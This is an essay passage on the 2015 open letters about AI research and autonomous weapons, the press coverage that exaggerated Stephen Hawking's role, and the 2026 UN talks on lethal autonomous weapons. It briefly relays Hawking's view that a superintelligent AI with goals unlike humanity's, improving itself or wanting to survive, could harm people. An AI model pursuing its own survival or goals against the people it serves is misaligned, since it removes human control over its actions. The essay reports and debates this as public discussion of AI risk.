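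Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed such negotiations before the conference. Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the meeting ended on 21 November with states agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but they did not commit to binding rules.

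*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called for countries to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. both were gone, and the members had settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of this account is second-hand because the final sessions were closed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from the United States and Russia.

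Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could also see it negatively. Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Nakamitsu has a point, because in 2015 the members were deciding only whether to keep talking, and *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes the conference's chair as saying that they will now start drafting. But the draft need not prohibit anything, and Russia or the United States can block it again in 2028. Løvold concludes that countries serious about a ban will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could decline to join such a treaty, and its effect on them would then depend on the stigma that Human Rights Watch described.

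### Whether "years, not decades" was right

The forecast that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years has held up. ABC News reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflicts. In 2015, Korea already had something close to an autonomous weapon, a sentry robot with an automatic mode, which Walsh cited in *We Should Not Dismiss the Dangers of “Killer Robots” So Quickly*.

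The evidence that autonomous weapons have been used is weaker than it may appear. It comes largely from people who want a ban, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a drone or its pilot chose the target. Some of the claims are also broader than the letter's definition. Stop Killer Robots' director, Nicole van Rooijen, said in November 2026 that armies were deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". That would cover software that suggests targets for a person to approve, which the letter excludes.

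The larger prediction, that these weapons would become as common as Kalashnikovs, has not come true so far. ABC News reports no widespread rollout. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) says only that arms with minimal human oversight "may become common on battlefields". The signatories gave no date, so the eleven years since the letter do not disprove their prediction.

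## How the press reported Hawking's signature

Galef announced the January letter on FLI's website as the work of "AI Leaders" and did not mention Hawking, but many reporters named him in their first sentence. Several also repeated his remark to the BBC a month earlier about the end of the human race, and readers could easily conclude that the other signatories had endorsed it too.

### Reports on the January letter

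The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* has a misleading headline, since the signatories pledged nothing and wanted more research. The article itself is more accurate. It names FLI as the drafter, mentions the hope of eradicating disease and poverty, and quotes the line "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do". But four of its 15 paragraphs are about Hawking's December remarks, and the video caption quotes him as saying that humans "couldn't compete and would be superseded". The article also credits Hawking with spelling out the dangers of "a rampant AI answerable only to itself". Nothing like that appears in the letter, but anyone who read only this article would probably assume that it did.

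CNET ran a stranger headline, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). The article began with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" and described experts as preparing for the day "when -- not if --" machines become smarter than people, though the priorities document calls the probability of such machines only "non-negligible". Its opening paragraphs name the founders of DeepMind and staff at IBM and Microsoft but not Hawking, so a reporter could make the letter sound frightening without relying on his name.

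AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) is shorter and much closer to the letter's text. It named Hawking first among the signatories, left out his earlier remarks and quoted three consecutive sentences of the letter. Its one mistake was to list indiscriminate weapons, the legal liability of self-driving cars and the loss of control over AI as concerns "raised in the letter", when they are in the attached document. CIO's headline, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, was perhaps one of the fairest of that week.

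Other outlets fell in between. ITPro's headline, *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, quoted the letter's only cautionary word, and the article then mentioned Hawking's December warning. Gizmodo called the letter a "Letter of Warning", though its writer explained in the article that the signatories did not want a ban on AI research. The writer had signed the letter, so at least one signatory called it a warning, unless an editor chose the headline.

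### Popular Science's rebuttal

Within days, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked the BBC and CNET by name, neither of which had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. The writer called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused many journalists of lying to their readers. In the writer's view, reporters who skipped the interviews used old quotations from Hawking and Musk instead, and the two had become "the collective voice of AI panic" although neither specialised in AI.

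The writer did interview two people involved. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter and the attached document, complained that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence", which was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about software that was faulty or went too far, and about systems that reach their goals in ways nobody anticipated. The writer gave the example of a mortgage lender's program that breaks privacy law by probing too deeply into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "responsible people".

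Selman also doubted that a machine could suddenly become vastly more capable by improving itself. He thought people who expected this were confusing what is possible in principle with what can be done in practice, because adding computing power to a system does not make its abilities grow exponentially. He expected machines to match people at some tasks within 10 or 20 years, but suspected that fundamental barriers might keep them from becoming great programmers or mathematicians. His doubt about mathematicians is now out of date, because in 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Selman thought that "a few people" should study runaway AI to find out whether there was a problem at all.

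Popular Science updated its article almost at once, when Musk announced his $10 million. The writer conceded that the article had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", but suggested that perhaps it had only understated how panicked Musk was. In his video announcement, Musk had talked about scenarios "where recovery of human civilization does not occur".

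The update was needed because, although Popular Science was right about the letter and right that reporters should have called the people behind it, the article was too reassuring about FLI. The institute's founders had set it up to reduce large-scale risks, and Selman himself spoke at a session on the intelligence explosion at the Puerto Rico conference. Selman also represented the views of only some signatories. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who had also signed the letter, were very worried about superintelligence.

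### Reports on the July letter

The July letter got far more attention. Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch, listed 1,821 articles in 41 languages, 594 of them in English, for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015). The total is somewhat inflated because it includes many reprints of the same agency stories and some articles only about a question-and-answer session Hawking was about to hold on Reddit.

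Most of the English headlines that Pattillo lists for 27 July name Hawking, Musk or both. The Mirror's was "Stephen Hawking claims racist killer robots could be used in vicious ethnic cleansing campaigns". The signatories did write that autonomous weapons would be ideal for killing members of a particular ethnic group, but the claim was not Hawking's own, and in the letter's scenario the warlord is racist, not the robot. The Register's headline was "ROBOTS will KILL US ALL", presumably as a joke.

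Rundle's *Musk, Hawking warn of 'inevitable' killer robot arms race* (2015), an article for Wired UK, makes a less obvious but more serious mistake by leaving out a condition. The signatories had written that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" *if* any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Rundle quoted the letter at length but never quoted that condition. CNBC also put "inevitable" in its headline. The condition matters because the signatories were asking for a ban, which would make little sense if countries could no longer prevent the race. Rundle quoted the request for a ban in the first paragraph, so a careful reader could have worked out that the race was still preventable.

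Rundle also wrote that the signatories considered AI weapons potentially more dangerous than nuclear bombs. Live Science made a similar claim in a report that The Christian Science Monitor reprinted as *Musk, Hawking*. The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons would be cheaper and easier to make than nuclear ones. Live Science also described weapons that humans "have no meaningful control over", but the quoted words are not in the letter.

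The letter has no addressee and never mentions the United Nations, but many reports said it was addressed to the UN. Gizmag wrote in its headline that the letter "petitions UN", and Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, described it as urging the UN to support a ban. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) called it "an open letter to the United Nations", although Hawking, Musk and Russell were all advisers to CSER.

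The journalists' mistake about the letter's text was understandable. Walsh, who helped present the letter, wrote in The Conversation's *Open letter* that it "urges the United Nations to support a ban", and reprinted the full text below. The reports were right about the letter's purpose, which Walsh told Communications of the ACM was to "help move the UN talks along".

Some coverage was accurate. The Guardian's headline, "Musk, Wozniak and Hawking urge ban on warfare AI and autonomous weapons", correctly described what they had done. The NPR report on GBH opens with the letter's sentence about an arms race being "a bad idea" and attributes it to "a group of researchers and concerned citizens", which is a fair description of who signed.

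### Old quotations beside new signatures

The Next Web's *Musk and Hawking lead 1,000 strong call for AI weapons ban* (2015) called Hawking's support for the July letter unsurprising, "as he's already stated that AI could 'spell the end of the human race'". Live Science cited the same remark and added that the January letter had warned of "great dangers". Walsh also mentioned in his article that Hawking, Musk and Wozniak had recently warned about the dangers AI posed to mankind.

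Hawking made the remark and signed the letter, so a reporter can mention both without writing anything false. But linking them with "as" presents the earlier remark as his reason for signing. Readers then infer that the letter is about machines ending the human race, and they may attribute Hawking's view to everyone else who signed.

The January coverage exaggerated a risk that the priorities document does discuss, that people could lose control of AI. The July coverage shifted attention to that risk from autonomous weapons, the letter's subject. A machine that keeps redesigning itself until nobody can stop it is a different danger from a cheap drone that does exactly what a warlord wants. The 2014 Independent article would have given reporters better background, because Hawking and his co-authors discussed autonomous weapons in it.

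### Whether Bill Gates signed, and whether Hawking was an author

CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* names Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates among the signatories of the January letter, and Malay Mail (2015) repeated this a day later. The claim is probably false. FLI's page for the letter lists 86 prominent signatories, including Wozniak and the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, but not Gates. It would be odd to leave out someone so famous, but the list is only a selection from more than 11,000 signatures, so he may still have signed.

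Reporters could easily have assumed, wrongly, that Gates had signed the letter along with Hawking and Musk. He had publicly shared their concerns, and FLI named the three together in its July press release about the research grants. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reports that he still agreed with them the following year.

At least one online reference page credits Hawking and Musk with writing the January letter. The evidence suggests that Russell, Tegmark and others drafted it, and Hawking wrote only that he had "signed" it. Some of the confusion comes from loose wording in the first reports. Gizmodo, for example, switched from "signatories" to "authors" within a few paragraphs. The BBC was more careful about this distinction than most outlets.

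### Hawking's own account

Hawking described the January letter himself in his Reddit AMA ("Ask Me Anything"), in which users put questions to a guest. Reddit, Wired and Nokia launched it on 27 July, the day news of the weapons letter broke. The moderators explain in Hawking (2015), *Science AMA Series*, that they collected questions first, Hawking chose the ones he felt he could answer, and they posted his replies in October. According to CNN, users sent in more than 9,000 questions and he answered 11.

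In *Stephen Hawking's Reddit AMA to Focus on Artificial Intelligence*, Lachenal quotes Hawking's opening post. Hawking wrote that he had signed a letter "imploring researchers to balance the benefits of AI with the risks". He added that the letter acknowledged that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, but that it also "puts the onus on scientists" to keep "the human factor" central. His description is milder than most of the headlines and somewhat stronger than the letter, which does not implore anyone or contain the word "risk".

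Reporters made his description even stronger. Malay Mail reported that the signatories were "imploring researchers to proceed with caution" for fear that machines "could overtake the human race if left unchecked". The Christian Science Monitor's *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?* described a letter that "warned of the dangers of AI". Its next sentence quoted Hawking on disease and poverty.

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints Hawking's answers on AI with the questions. The first question came from an AI teacher who regularly ended up discussing *Terminator*-style robots with students. The teacher said the media often presented Hawking as believing in "evil AI", "though of course that's not what your signed letter says". Hawking agreed that the "media often misrepresent what is actually said" and said the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric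 project does not hate ants, he explained, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants".

Hawking objected to the idea of a hostile robot, but he still thought there was a danger. If a superintelligent AI's goals differed from humanity's, he wrote, "we're in trouble". The priorities document illustrates a similar danger with its example of a vacuum cleaner.

Another user described the January letter as "warning the society about the potential pitfalls" of AI, quoted its recommendation of more research, and asked whether a creature could ever be more intelligent than its creator. Hawking replied that it clearly could, since humans had evolved from less intelligent ancestors. Once AI became better than people at designing AI, he wrote, it might improve itself until its intelligence exceeded ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails". He did not comment on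 the letter or on the word "warning". A third user asked whether his "message aimed at warning us" was about current technology or the distant future. Hawking said it was about the future, that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive, and that research should start "today rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on". He was evidently comfortable with warning people, and his last answer was quite close to the letter's recommendation.

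The Independent reported the answers under a headline saying that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever" because humans "will be like ants". Hawking had said that the machine would cause trouble only if its goals conflicted with people's, and he used the ants as an example of what to avoid. The newspaper quoted his answer from "The real risk" onwards, leaving out the sentence before it about the media misrepresenting people. It also wrongly reported that experts had warned in the letter that computers would become too clever "before we even realise". Still, the headline roughly matched how bad Hawking thought things could get, and the line below it included his view that AI would be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". Tegmark mentioned The Independent, without complaint, among the outlets that had covered the answers.

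### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gives an annual Luddite Award for what it considers the year's worst anti-technology idea. The 2015 winners were "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". According to ITIF, they won 27 percent of a month-long public vote on ten nominees. Campaigners for a ban on "killer robots" were a separate nominee, and Hawking arguably belonged to both groups.

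Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, said that Hawking and Musk were not personally Luddites but had done the public a disservice by "demonizing AI in the popular imagination". He argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and voters, making them less willing to support AI research, and that society loses the productivity and higher wages AI would bring.

Russell and Tegmark (2015) had already answered the nomination on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They wrote that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the two open letters, and that the aim was to keep AI research going by ensuring its results were beneficial. They argued that biology and chemistry had flourished despite bans on biological and chemical weapons, and that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years the debate heated up. The mathematicians Alan Turing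 and Norbert Wiener had also pointed out that superhuman machines could cause problems, they wrote, and if those two were Luddites as well, "then the word has lost its meaning".

Their point about funding is the strongest, and investment has grown enormously since then. Atkinson could reply that it would have grown faster without the alarm, but that is hard to test. Their appeal to the letters is weaker. ITIF was attacking remarks such as Musk's about "summoning the demon", and researchers who signed a call for robust AI had not endorsed those remarks. Each side treated the letters and the celebrities' interviews as one thing, much as the newspapers had.

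### Galanos on prestigious commentators

The sociologist Vassilis Galanos objected instead to who had led the debate. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), he studied public warnings about AI between 2014 and 2018 and argued that they came from "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. He traced their influence on government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US, and found an "overall absence of experts" in the debate. In his doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), based partly on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, he gave Hawking and Musk as examples and again noted that the people who build AI were rarely heard.

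This describes the headlines fairly, but not the letters themselves. Newspapers mostly led with Hawking and Musk, even though Russell had worked on AI for decades and helped to produce both letters. CSER identified the first 70 or so signatories of the January letter as AI scientists and AI safety researchers, and AI Magazine noted that many Fellows of the AAAI had signed by the end of the year. Stop Killer Robots counted nearly 3,000 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories of the July letter, though signatories from outside those fields far outnumbered them.

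Galanos could reply, correctly, that signing a letter is not the same as being heard, and that specialists such as Selman did not share Hawking's fears. But the specialists were available, and Popular Science found two people to interview, so their absence from the coverage was partly reporters' choice. Hawking also did not invent his arguments. When Reddit users asked him why a machine would want to survive, he credited the answer to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose name is 17 places above his on the January letter.
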